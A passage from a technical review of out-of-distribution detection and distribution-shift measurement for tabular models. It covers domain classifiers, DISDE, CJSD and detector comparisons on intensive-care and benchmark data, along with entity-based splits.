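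The domain classifier also shows which columns separate the parts. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, their classifier relied most on age, as expected. After the tester deletes the splitting feature, the same check reveals proxies for it. It can also reveal columns that should have been left out. Kentaro Oda warns in *What Changed?* (2026), a preprint on monitoring data streams, that a steadily rising column, such as a record number, separates any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

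A domain classifier, like any monitor that uses only the features, misses conditional shifts. In Oda's tests on simulated streams, one detected the pure covariate shift but none of the cases in which only the rule linking inputs to outcomes had changed. Detecting those cases requires the outcomes, which testers have but most deployed monitors do not.

### Dividing a performance drop in two

Cai and colleagues use a domain classifier to estimate how much of a model's extra error comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in P(Y|X). Their method, DISDE, compares the two parts on a shared population made up of the kinds of row common in both. The steps below use the fever example with the age column deleted and equal numbers of patients in each part.

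1. Measure the model's error in each part. It is 30.0% on the younger patients and 48.0% on the older ones.
2. Train a domain classifier on the features.
3. Weight each ID row by the probability that it is OOD, and each OOD row by the probability that it is ID. Rows that the classifier can't place count most, and both weighted groups now have the same mix of features, with 68% of patients lacking a fever.
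4. Measure the weighted errors, which are 26.3% for the younger patients and 46.8% for the older ones.
5. Subtract in order. Moving from the younger patients to the shared mix changes the error by −3.7 points. Switching to the older patients' pneumonia rates adds 20.5 points, and moving to the older patients' own mix adds 1.2.

The first and last changes are due to the input shift and the middle one to the conditional shift, and the three add up to the 18-point gap. The conditional shift contributes more than 18 points here, because the input shift alone would have made the task slightly easier.

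On splits that kept the age column, the method's results matched the proof. For the model trained only on people aged 25 or under, it attributed the loss mainly to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Liu and colleagues sampled Californians so that younger people made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the method attributed none of the drop to P(Y|X). For the West Virginia model without education, however, it attributed a substantial share of the loss to P(Y|X).

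DISDE needs a population shared by both datasets. Cai and colleagues had one even in their most extreme age test, because the general population includes people under 25. If a tester holds out everyone aged 65 or over and keeps the age column, there is no shared population. A trained classifier would probably still give a few patients close to the cutoff an intermediate probability, and the method would return a figure based almost entirely on them. In that case, the tester should check how many rows carry most of the weight before interpreting the result.

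### Two classifiers, with and without the outcome

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) proposes the conditional Jensen-Shannon discrepancy (CJSD), which doesn't involve a predictive model. The CJSD is how much better a classifier can tell the two parts apart when it is given the outcome as well as the inputs. If P(Y|X) is the same in both parts, the outcome shouldn't help. The paper is a single-author preprint posted in August 2026, and its results come from Oda's own tests.

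1. Take equal numbers of rows from the two parts and record which part each came from.
2. Train one classifier to predict the part from the features.
3. Train another to predict the part from the features and the outcome.
4. Score each classifier on rows it was not trained on, using the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct part. Guessing 50% every time gives ln 2, or 0.6931.
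5. The input part is 0.6931 minus the average loss of the classifier that sees only the features.
6. The conditional part, the CJSD itself, is that average loss minus the average loss of the classifier that also sees the outcome. The spread of the row-by-row differences gives a confidence interval.

In the fever example, ideal classifiers would have losses of 0.6425 without the outcome and 0.6118 with it. The input part is 0.051 and the conditional part is 0.031. If the tester restores the age column, the classifier needs only that column, so its loss is 0 and the input part is the full 0.6931. The conditional part is then 0, which agrees with the proof but is no evidence about P(Y|X).

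The two parts can't add up to more than 0.6931, so when a split is very separable, the conditional part has to be small. Oda treats a small CJSD as inconclusive in such cases. In *What Changed?* he labels a split "incomparable" if its input part exceeds 90% of the maximum. Many hard holdouts that keep the splitting feature would exceed this limit, so the measure is most useful for biased samples and for holdouts with the feature deleted.

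Oda tested CJSD on 202 pairs of datasets, some synthetic and the rest from two real tables, Electricity and Covertype. He created covariate shifts by biased sampling along a principal component and conditional shifts by reassigning the labels within a chosen region. He scored a measure by the probability that it gives a higher value to a conditional-shift pair than to a covariate-shift pair.

| Measure | Score |
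|---|---|
| CJSD | 1.00 |
| Estimate of the same quantity from nearest neighbours | 1.00 |
| Classifier test that shuffles outcomes among similar rows | 0.90 |
| Measures based on how well models carry over between the two datasets | 0.78–0.82 |
| Distances between the input distributions | 0.00 |

Distances between inputs score 0 because they react only to the covariate shifts, so they rank every pair in the wrong order. Measures that apply a model from one dataset to the other do not distinguish poor extrapolation from a change in P(Y|X). CJSD was close to 0 on all the pure covariate shifts from the real tables. When Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of the rows in Covertype, CJSD also detected the change, which no input measure could.

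A perfect score on these pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conditional shifts were deliberate relabellings and the simpler nearest-neighbour estimate did equally well. CJSD did better only with many columns. Oda hid two informative columns among irrelevant ones, with 6,000 rows in each part. The nearest-neighbour estimate fell to 0.72 at 64 columns, while CJSD stayed at 1.00 up to 128 columns with random forests and up to 256 with gradient boosting. The estimates themselves shrank as columns were added, so a value near 0 on a table as wide as the intensive-care data, which has 593 columns, might mean only that the classifiers missed the change.

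A CJSD estimate can also be positive when there is no conditional shift. Oda built a case in which only the spread of the inputs changed, which a linear classifier can't detect from the features. The outcome happened to carry the missing information, so the estimate was 0.024 when the true value was 0. That error is most of the size of the real conditional shift in the fever example. With gradient boosting instead of a linear classifier, the estimate was about 0. Oda proves that any overestimate is at most the amount by which the features-only classifier falls short of the best possible one, so a tester should put the most effort into that classifier.

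When a split separates men from women, CJSD measures whether the outcome still depends on sex after accounting for the other columns. This dependence becomes conditional shift when the sex column is deleted. In the Adult data, Oda's CJSD estimate was 3.9 standard errors above a control in which he had redrawn the outcomes to remove the dependence. Bouvier and colleagues' Adult split, which trains on men and deletes the sex column, therefore probably contains some conditional shift as well as covariate shift.

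This is weak evidence about the size of the shift, because in a table of nearly 50,000 rows even a small dependence can be significant. Liu and colleagues found only a small relative regret when they trained on white men in Adult and tested on non-white women, and concluded that P(Y|X) largely carries over. The two findings are compatible because P(Y|X) can change without causing regret. In the fever example, a model trained on the older patients would be right for only 52% of them, the same as the original model, so the regret is 0 even though the pneumonia rate without a fever has risen from 20% to 50%. The original model's predicted probabilities are wrong, however. Anyone using the Adult split to test monitors that rely on a model's confidence should therefore also compare the model's predicted rate of high earners among women with the actual rate.

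## Comparing detectors that score single rows

A row-level detector can use a model's confidence, the distance from a row to the training rows, an estimate of how common such rows are, or the disagreement between several models. In published tests, distance and density methods usually find shifted rows better than confidence scores do. But on splits of a single hospital database by age or sex, nearly every detector scores close to 0.5.

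### Scores from a classifier's predictions

A classifier computes a number called a logit, z_k, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The simplest detector, a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed for images and text, assumes that the classifier is less sure about unfamiliar rows. Its score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x).

A patient with an 88% probability of pneumonia therefore scores 0.12.

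The energy score uses the logits directly:

s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)).

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are. Patients with logits (2, 0) and (6, 4) both have a top probability of 0.88, but their energy scores are −2.13 and −6.13, so the energy detector scores the first patient as less familiar.

An ensemble detector trains several models on the same table, usually from different random starting points, and measures how much they disagree. For M models, a common score is

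s(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ(x)),

where pₘ is the prediction of model m, p̄ is the average prediction and H is the entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two models each give a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. They agree that the case is a toss-up, and the score is 0. If one says 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.37. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty. They call the average entropy of the individual models aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects noise in the outcome itself.

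### Distances, densities and reconstruction errors

The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from a row to its k closest training rows:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖x − x₍ᵢ₎‖.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from a row to the mean of the closest class, allowing for how widely the columns vary and how they are correlated:

s(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k).

Here h(x) is usually the row's representation in a hidden layer of the classifier, μ_k is the mean of class k and C is the covariance matrix. Suppose age and number of medicines have a correlation of 0.8. A patient one standard deviation above the mean for both gets a score of 1.1. A patient one standard deviation below the mean for age and one above it for medicines is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but gets a score of 10. The classifier is trained to predict the outcome, so its hidden layer may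 contain little information about columns that don't help with that prediction.

Density methods score a row by −log p(x), where p is an estimate of how the training data is distributed. A normalising flow that transforms the data with a function g gives the score

s(x) = −log N(g(x)) − log |det J(x)|,

where N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. If age is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then g(x) = (x − 50)/10. A 50-year-old scores 3.2 and an 80-year-old 7.7. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours, so a patient in a sparse region scores low if the neighbours' surroundings are equally sparse.

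For an autoencoder that compresses rows with a function e and rebuilds them with a function d, the score is s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Zadorozhny and colleagues advise hospitals to choose density estimators over scores based on a model's own uncertainty, but list several weaknesses. Many density estimators suit numeric columns better than categorical ones, and LOF becomes slow on large tables. Density estimators can also flag legitimate but rare cases, such as patients with an uncommon outcome. Fitting a separate density to each outcome doesn't solve this, because the hospital doesn't yet know the outcome when it scores the patient.

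### Scores from tabular foundation models

All the methods above must be refit for each new training set. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN instead takes the training rows and the new rows together as input and predicts in a single pass. A tester can apply any confidence score to the model's predicted probabilities.

Two models from 2026 produce a detection score directly. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, present ICED, which they pretrained on synthetic tables with known densities. Given a table D and a new row x, it outputs

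f(x | D) ≈ log p(x) + c,

and the detector's score is −f(x | D). The unknown constant c is the same for every row scored against D, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In training, one penalty made the output match the true density in regions where data is common, and another applied whenever the model ranked two rows in the wrong order.

*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces OutFormer, a detector trained on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. Given a set of ordinary rows, it predicts whether each new row is an outlier. Its training outliers include rows with inflated noise and rows generated after the researchers broke or reversed a causal link between two columns.

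### Confidence scores on seven public tables

Bouvier and colleagues compared 30 uncertainty scores with a row's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. They used the seven categorical splits described earlier, with the splitting feature deleted, and trained six kinds of model. For each one they calculated a confidence score after isotonic calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies, and three scores from conformal prediction, which ranks each prediction against those on a set of calibration rows. For CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method, and the ensemble of ten networks, they also calculated total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Every figure in the table is an average over the seven datasets and ten random seeds.

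| Model | Uncertainty scores | AUROC for OOD rows | AUROC for the model's own errors, using plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4 | 0.460–0.486 | 0.768 |
| Random forest | 4 | 0.560–0.576 | 0.797 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 4 | 0.503–0.512 | 0.794 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4 | 0.453–0.461 | 0.793 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 7 | 0.470–0.579 | 0.798 |
| CatBoost | 7 | 0.502–0.551 | 0.806 |
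| Ten-neighbour distance (no model) | – | 0.639 | – |

The best uncertainty score reached only 0.579, well below the distance, which also did best at detecting shifted batches. Confidence is still useful for its original purpose, finding rows that the model gets wrong (last column). Epistemic uncertainty was the best of the ensemble's scores for finding OOD rows, but its AUROC for finding errors was 0.748, compared with 0.798 for total uncertainty. The gap was wider for CatBoost, at 0.676 compared with 0.806.

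The distance score's lead is less certain than it looks. Bouvier and colleagues describe the ten neighbours as having the same label as the row being scored, but a new row has no label yet. The score is the same for all six models, so it can't have used a model's prediction instead. If the researchers used the true outcome, the score relied on information that a deployed monitor would lack.

The other reason is the possible leak in the Covertype split. If the distance scored 1 on Covertype and 0.579 on each of the other six tables, its average would be 0.639, so a leak in that one table could account for its whole lead over the best uncertainty score.

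### Twenty-four detectors on intensive-care records

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. The figures here come from their 2023 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2025. They tested seven density-based detectors, a group in which they include autoencoders and LOF, and 17 post-hoc detectors, which work on top of a trained classifier. They attached each post-hoc detector to three networks trained to predict death in hospital: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a ResNet, which adds shortcut connections between layers, and an FT-Transformer, which uses attention to relate columns. Including the density-based detectors, this makes 58 combinations.

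The table gives the AUROC of seven combinations, averaged over five runs. "Other database" means the OOD patients came from the other of the two databases. The remaining columns are near-OOD splits, with the training group in brackets.

| Detector | eICU: other database | eICU: ethnicity (Caucasian) | eICU: age (over 70) | MIMIC-IV: other database | MIMIC-IV: first ward (cardiovascular) | MIMIC-IV: age (over 70) |
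|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbour, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Maximum softmax, MLP | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Maximum softmax, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
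| Maximum softmax, FT-Transformer | 0.743 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is almost solved, which is true of the best detectors, but the task is easy. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted eICU and the older MIMIC-III together, the two databases barely overlapped. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also prepared their two databases with different software, so a detector may be reacting partly to the processing rather than the patients.

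The near-OOD results are much worse. All 58 combinations scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the eICU age split and between 0.47 and 0.57 on the MIMIC-IV age split. On the splits by sex, scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.55 in eICU and from 0.46 to 0.52 in MIMIC-IV. The highest scores came from splitting patients by the ward that first admitted them, where a variational autoencoder reached 0.797 and several transformer-based detectors came close. Even there, a hospital couldn't easily act on the scores, because to catch 95% of the patients from other wards, the variational autoencoder would also flag 72% of ordinary patients.

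Two detectors with the same AUROC can behave differently at that threshold. When the OOD patients came from eICU, two post-hoc detectors on the MLP both had an AUROC of about 0.80, but one had an FPR95 of 60% and the other 82%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call the one with the lower FPR95 definitely better at this threshold, but the standard deviations over five runs were 29 and 17 percentage points, respectively, so the difference could be chance.

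They also found that a better classifier isn't necessarily a better base for a detector. The FT-Transformer predicted death best in both databases, with AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.801, but the Mahalanobis score worked better with the ResNet than with the FT-Transformer in both far-OOD tests.

The count of 24 detectors somewhat overstates their variety, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues count maximum softmax probability and temperature scaling as separate detectors. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the rows. On the ResNet and the FT-Transformer, the two detectors had identical averages in all six tests.

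The researchers multiplied one feature by a constant. As the constant increased, distance and density methods got better at detecting the shifted rows, while confidence scores from the MLP and ResNet got worse. The table shows the average results on eICU.

| Detector | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
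| Maximum softmax, FT-Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Maximum softmax, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Maximum softmax, MLP | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |

### Why some detectors score below chance

Ulmer and colleagues reported the same failure on scaled features in 2020. They multiplied features by up to 10,000. For most of the confidence and ensemble scores they tested, AUROC fell as the factor grew, so the models were least uncertain about the most obviously corrupted rows.

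Suppose a hospital predicts death from heart rate using the logit z = 0.02 × (heart rate − 85) − 2. A patient with the average heart rate of 85 has a 12% predicted risk of death and a maximum-softmax score of 0.12, where a lower score means a more familiar row. If an error multiplies that heart rate by 10, the logit rises to 13.3, the predicted risk exceeds 99.999% and the score drops to about 0.000002. The detector therefore rates an impossible heart rate of 850 as more familiar than any correctly recorded one.

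Networks with ReLU units behave similarly, because far enough from the training data their logits change linearly along any straight line. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the MLP and ResNet became more confident further from the training data in every direction, while the FT-Transformer did so only in some directions. Among the neural classifiers that Ulmer and colleagues tested, two kinds of Bayesian model were exceptions. One of them, Bayes by Backprop, could recognise corrupted data but predicted death in MIMIC-III too poorly to be useful, with an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.847 for an ordinary network.

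Confidence scores can also fall below chance on realistic rows if the shifted group contains more of the cases on which the model is confident. In the hospital that records only fever, the model trained on younger patients gives a pneumonia risk of 20% without a fever and 60% with one, so the maximum-softmax scores are 0.2 and 0.4. Among older patients, 80% have no fever, compared with 50% of younger ones. The older patients therefore tend to score lower, and the AUROC is 0.35, even though the model makes more errors on them. Something similar may explain why confidence scores did especially badly when Ulmer and colleagues held out patients with planned admissions, if these patients have a low risk of death and the model predicts this with high confidence.

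The flow's score of 0.318 on the first-ward split needs another explanation, because a flow doesn't use the classifier. Many patients may share the same value in some column, such as a count of measurements. A flow can assign a repeated value such a high density that it outweighs every other column. If 80% of the OOD patients and 40% of the ID patients had that value, a score dominated by this column would have an AUROC of 0.30. Zadorozhny and colleagues found the flow to be one of the best detectors on Amsterdam data, but they also suspected categorical columns when it failed on one small group.

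### Foundation models on anomalies and unseen classes

Tests of tabular foundation models as detectors have mostly not used covariate shift. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested detection under semantic shift. They removed each class in turn from four datasets, trained seven models on the remaining classes, and scored rows by the maximum predicted probability. They also tested the models on covariate shift, but measured only how well the models predicted, not whether the models could detect the shifted rows.

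TabPFN v2 is ahead on only two of the four datasets in Cheng and colleagues' table, although they write that it did better than the other models on all four. On the datasets about eye movements and contraceptive choice, all seven models had AUROCs between 0.502 and 0.527, so none was useful. An MLP did better than TabPFN v2 on red wine (0.700 against 0.533) but worse on white wine (0.400 against 0.667). Every AUROC on the wine data is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that very few rows determined the results.

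They also report the share of rows from unseen classes that received a top probability between 0.4 and 0.6. On the eye-movement data, a random forest had the highest share of any model, at 72%. But its AUROC there was 0.509, so it must have been almost as uncertain about rows from classes in its training data. The 72% detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of rows from those training classes that fall in the same range.

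Marszałek and colleagues tested ICED on ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets in which the OOD rows are anomalies such as fraud or faults. When the context contained only ordinary rows, ICED had a mean AUROC of 0.883, third of 26 methods. TabICL, another foundation model, scored 0.892, and TabPFN scored 0.846. Two classical methods, a Gaussian mixture and nearest neighbours, scored 0.879 and 0.871, within about 0.02 of the best.

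The ranking changed when the context included some unlabelled anomalies. ICED fell to 0.767, TabICL to 0.731, nearest neighbours to 0.700 and the Gaussian mixture to 0.659. The training part of a held-out group split contains no OOD rows, so such a split can't show how contamination affects a detector. A tester can check this by leaving a small number of OOD rows in the training data.

On the same benchmark, Ding, Wen and colleagues report an average rank of 4.02 for OutFormer, compared with 4.74 for a detector based on TabPFN and 5.05 for nearest neighbours. They say that OutFormer significantly outperforms all the baselines, but their paired tests give p-values of 0.12 against the TabPFN detector and 0.06 against nearest neighbours, both above their 0.05 threshold.

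ADBench also favours certain methods. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that its anomalies mostly resemble random noise added to every column, which nearest-neighbour distances detect easily. A patient who is unusual only in age, or only in the combination of age and medicines, is a different kind of outlier. They also point out that ADBench contains near-duplicate datasets and that nearly half of its datasets have fewer than 20 columns. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets, but its OOD rows are also anomalies, held-out classes or synthetic outliers.

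High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about feature-value splits, where the OOD rows may be ordinary patients who happen to be older. Testing ICED on such splits would take little work, since the tester only has to supply the ID training rows as context, not fit a new model for each split. Two limits of its pretraining tables could affect the results. They had 2 to 50 columns, so an intensive-care table with 593 is far outside that range. They also drew each categorical column independently of the others, so they had no examples of a category that is common in one group of patients and rare in another.

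### Tuning and averaging

Tuning on the test rows can make a detector that does no better than chance look useful. Suppose the OOD group has 50 rows and the tester tries 20 settings, all with a true AUROC of 0.5. The measured AUROCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 20 would be about 0.58 on average, as high as the best uncertainty score in Bouvier and colleagues' comparison.

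Choosing the sign of a score after seeing the results is also tuning. Reversing the sign of the flow's score would raise its AUROC on the first-ward split from 0.318 to 0.682, but lower it from 1 to 0 on the eICU patients when the OOD rows come from MIMIC-IV.

The tester can tune some detectors on ID rows alone, for example by choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out training data or the flow that gives such data the highest density. There is no equally natural way to choose the number of neighbours, so the tester should fix it in advance or report results for several values. If tuning requires OOD rows, they should come from a different split, preferably of a different table. Every detector should get the same tuning effort and the same information, so none should use true outcomes. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues go further and withhold the test labels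 of 200 datasets so that nobody can tune on them.

Splits of the same table are not independent evidence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report eight near-OOD splits, but these come from two databases, and the same patients appear repeatedly. A detector that handles the columns of eICU badly may fail on all four eICU splits. Bouvier and colleagues' ten random seeds show how much the results vary between runs, but the experiment still covers only seven tables. If two detectors are equally good, there is a 12.5% chance that one or the other wins on at least six of seven tables, so such a result is weak evidence.

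Averages can also hide changes in which detector does better. On the three eICU tests in the table above, the flow averages 0.70 and the autoencoder 0.67. On the three MIMIC-IV tests, the flow averages 0.57 and the autoencoder 0.79. Over all six tests, the flow averages 0.64 and the autoencoder 0.73, which hides the flow's better results on eICU, both at spotting patients from another database and on the ethnicity split. A comparison should therefore report the result for each split and how often each detector fell below 0.5.

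A detector's score also means little without an estimate of how much the shifted rows differ from the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that detectors may do poorly on their near-OOD groups because those groups overlap with the training data. They argue that overlap can't explain poor detection of scaled features, where the corrupted rows clearly differ from the originals, although scaling leaves values of 0 unchanged.

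For the other splits, the tester can use the domain classifier described earlier to measure how separable the two groups are. The classifier's AUROC serves as the ceiling, and the tester can report the fraction of the available signal that a detector found as (AUROC − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5). The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.794 on the first-ward split would be 98% of the available signal if the ceiling were 0.80 and 60% if it were 0.99.

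## Whether rows from an unseen group should be flagged

A feature-value split labels every row of the held-out group as OOD, so a detector gets a higher AUROC the more of them it flags. This is appropriate only if the model should not make predictions for that group, as medical benchmarks assume. Much of the work on images and a recent benchmark on tables instead assume that the model should accept known classes from an unfamiliar source and that the detector should reject only unknown classes. The same detectors can rank in opposite orders under the two assumptions.

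### The case for deferring

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a model's performance is not guaranteed on patients unlike those in its training data, so a hospital should detect such patients before using the model's predictions. Ulmer and colleagues take the same view and call data OOD after any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Their best evidence is that the models predicted death less accurately for emergency admissions without showing greater uncertainty. A hospital would notice the problem only after treating several such patients, when the wrong predictions might already have caused harm.

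Deferring also suits tasks with two outcomes, where a detector that looked only for new classes would have nothing to find. But it can withhold useful predictions. When Ulmer and colleagues used eICU as OOD data for models trained on MIMIC-III, the mortality predictions carried over well. A perfect detector would have withheld them for every patient in eICU.

### The case for accepting

Yang and colleagues note in their survey that some researchers reject covariate-shifted inputs because performance usually drops on them. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that rejecting such inputs contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from a single collection of chest X-rays. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as ID because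 the classifier should work on them too, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as OOD.

Changing the rule had a large effect on their test with handwritten digits. The energy score separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.997, and the Mahalanobis score got 0.884. When the researchers added digits from two other sources, including photographs of house numbers, to the ID test set, the energy score's AUROC fell to 0.255 and the Mahalanobis score's to 0.791. The added digits made up 78% of the ID test images, so the new figures mostly reflect how each detector scores them. On the original test, a score based on image style, with almost no information about which character an image shows, had reached 0.998.

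*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports the same problem with photographs. Seven detectors could not reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many covariate-shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Even researchers who count covariate shift as OOD have trouble defining OOD precisely. Zhang and colleagues propose calling a distribution OOD if nearly all of it lies where the training data has almost no density. By that definition, patients aged 65 or over are OOD for a model trained only on younger patients, whatever illness they have. If the tester deletes the age column and the two groups overlap in the other columns, the same patients are no longer OOD.

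*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) avoids the conflict by treating semantic and covariate shift separately, with a detection task for each. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a third practice, deciding case by case whether to accept covariate-shifted inputs instead of accepting or rejecting them all.

### Opposite rankings from the same scores

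Suppose the hospital trains on patients under 65 with influenza, pneumonia or a cold, and two detectors score these six test patients.

| Patient | Illness | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | Influenza | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Under 65 | Cold | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 65 or over | Pneumonia | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 65 or over | Influenza | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Under 65 | New virus | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Under 65 | New virus | 0.7 | 0.9 |

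If the hospital wants to defer on every untested group, the last four patients are OOD. Detector A ranks all 8 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and detector B ranks 6 of 8 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. If only unknown classes are OOD, the positives are the two patients with the new virus. Detector A ranks them above the younger patients but below the older ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, while detector B's is 1.

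Without the virus patients, the table is an ordinary age split, on which detector A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. B fails under the first rule, but its score is ideal under the second, because older patients with known illnesses should look no more unusual than younger ones. The near-chance scores that Azizmalayeri and colleagues found on their age splits could likewise be a failure or the ideal result, depending on the rule. A useless detector would also score 0.5, so distinguishing it from a good one requires rows from an unknown class.

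### Splitting by entity

Wu and colleagues apply the second rule to tables, where the unfamiliar source is a new entity, and call the task open-entity detection. Testers can set this up with any table that has several classes and a column identifying the entity.

1. Choose one class to play the unknown class and remove it from the training rows.
2. Divide the entities at random into training and test entities, and keep all rows of an entity on the same side.
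3. Remove the identifier from the model's inputs, since an unseen identifier would give every new entity away.
4. Score known-class rows and unknown-class rows from the test entities, and calculate the AUROC between them.

A feature-value split selects the held-out group by its feature values, for example the oldest patients. An entity split holds out sellers or hospitals at random, so the held-out ones should resemble the remaining ones as much as the remaining ones resemble each other.

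A random split of rows usually puts the same entities in the training and test data, which can hide a detector's weaker performance on new entities. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 when the ID rows come from sellers in the training data and 0.70 when they come from new sellers. If a quarter of the ID test rows come from new sellers, the measured AUROC is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.85, and the tester can't recover the two components from that figure alone.

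Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NEO-Tab, partly from a collection of 142 tasks that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced to test predictive models on more than random splits. They kept tables with at least three classes, an entity or time structure, and a size within the stated limits of TabPFN v2. Six tasks with official grouped or temporal splits qualified, and they added ten tables with an entity such as a person or a course. Two of the 16 tables had too few test rows, leaving 14. In the temporal tables, a block of time counts as an entity. The smallest class with at least 30 rows serves as the unknown class.

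On the six official tasks, all eight detectors lost AUROC when ID test rows from familiar entities were replaced with ID rows from new ones and the OOD rows stayed the same. The loss ranged from 0.052 for isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random cuts can isolate, to 0.158 for the Mahalanobis score on TabPFN's internal representation. The ranking of the detectors also changed.

A stricter check used one fixed set of example rows per trial on all 14 tables. Of 14 detectors, 13 scored known-class rows from new entities as more OOD than known-class rows from familiar ones. Their AUROC for separating known-class rows from the same unknown-class rows fell by up to 20.3 points when the known-class rows came from new entities. The loss was larger for foundation models, but other models also had it. The confidence score lost 8.5 to 9.2 points on three foundation models, 5.1 on CatBoost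 and 2.1 on TabM, a neural network trained separately on each table.

Some testers convert scores to ranks within each test batch, which hides any shift in the scores of a whole batch. A batch of rows from new sellers then always runs from the lowest rank to the highest, however far its scores have moved. Wu and colleagues measure this shift as the probability that an in-distribution row from a new entity outscores one from a familiar entity, which is the AUROC a feature-value split would give. For the nearest-neighbour distance, this probability was 14.1 percentage points from the ideal 50%, but only 2.1 points from it after ranking within batches.

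### Where confidence and distance fail

On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 for the unknown class and 0.51 for known classes from new entities. A confidence detector therefore scored the new entities as more anomalous than the unknown class, and its AUROC was 0.177. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.867 on the same table.

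Wu and colleagues explain the low confidence with a simplified model of a foundation model. Each example row adds weight to its own class, and the weight shrinks with the example's distance from the row being classified. For a row far from all the examples, the weights are almost zero, so the predicted probabilities return to a default, whether the row comes from a new seller or an unknown class.

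This explanation does not cover every failure. On three other tables, rows far from the examples received higher confidence, and the confidence score's AUROC against the unknown class was between 0.13 and 0.23. For example, suppose a model distinguishes influenza from a cold mainly by temperature, and a new virus causes a temperature of 40 °C and loss of smell. The model may predict influenza with high confidence because the smell column isn't needed to separate influenza from a cold.

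A distance over all columns could detect the loss of smell, but it also increases with differences unrelated to the illness. If a second hospital's patients are heavier and take more medicines, the distance also flags their ordinary influenza cases. In the fixed-context check, nearest-neighbour distance lost 7.3 points on new entities, and the two distances in the internal representation lost 15.7 and 20.3.

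### Calibrating on held-out entities

Wu and colleagues' method, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), relies on a foundation model having information only about the entities in its labelled example rows. In a table of listings, removing a seller's rows from the examples makes that seller new to the model without retraining.

1. Divide the sellers into up to five groups. Remove one group's listings from the examples, score them using the rest, and repeat for each group. Every listing now has the scores it would have had if its seller were new.
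2. Repeat with random fifths of the listings. Most sellers then still have other listings among the examples, so these scores show how familiar sellers look.
3. Use the scores from step 1 as the reference. Convert each score of a new listing to its percentile among them, and then to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A listing further from the examples than 97.5% of the reference gets 1.96, and one at the median gets 0.
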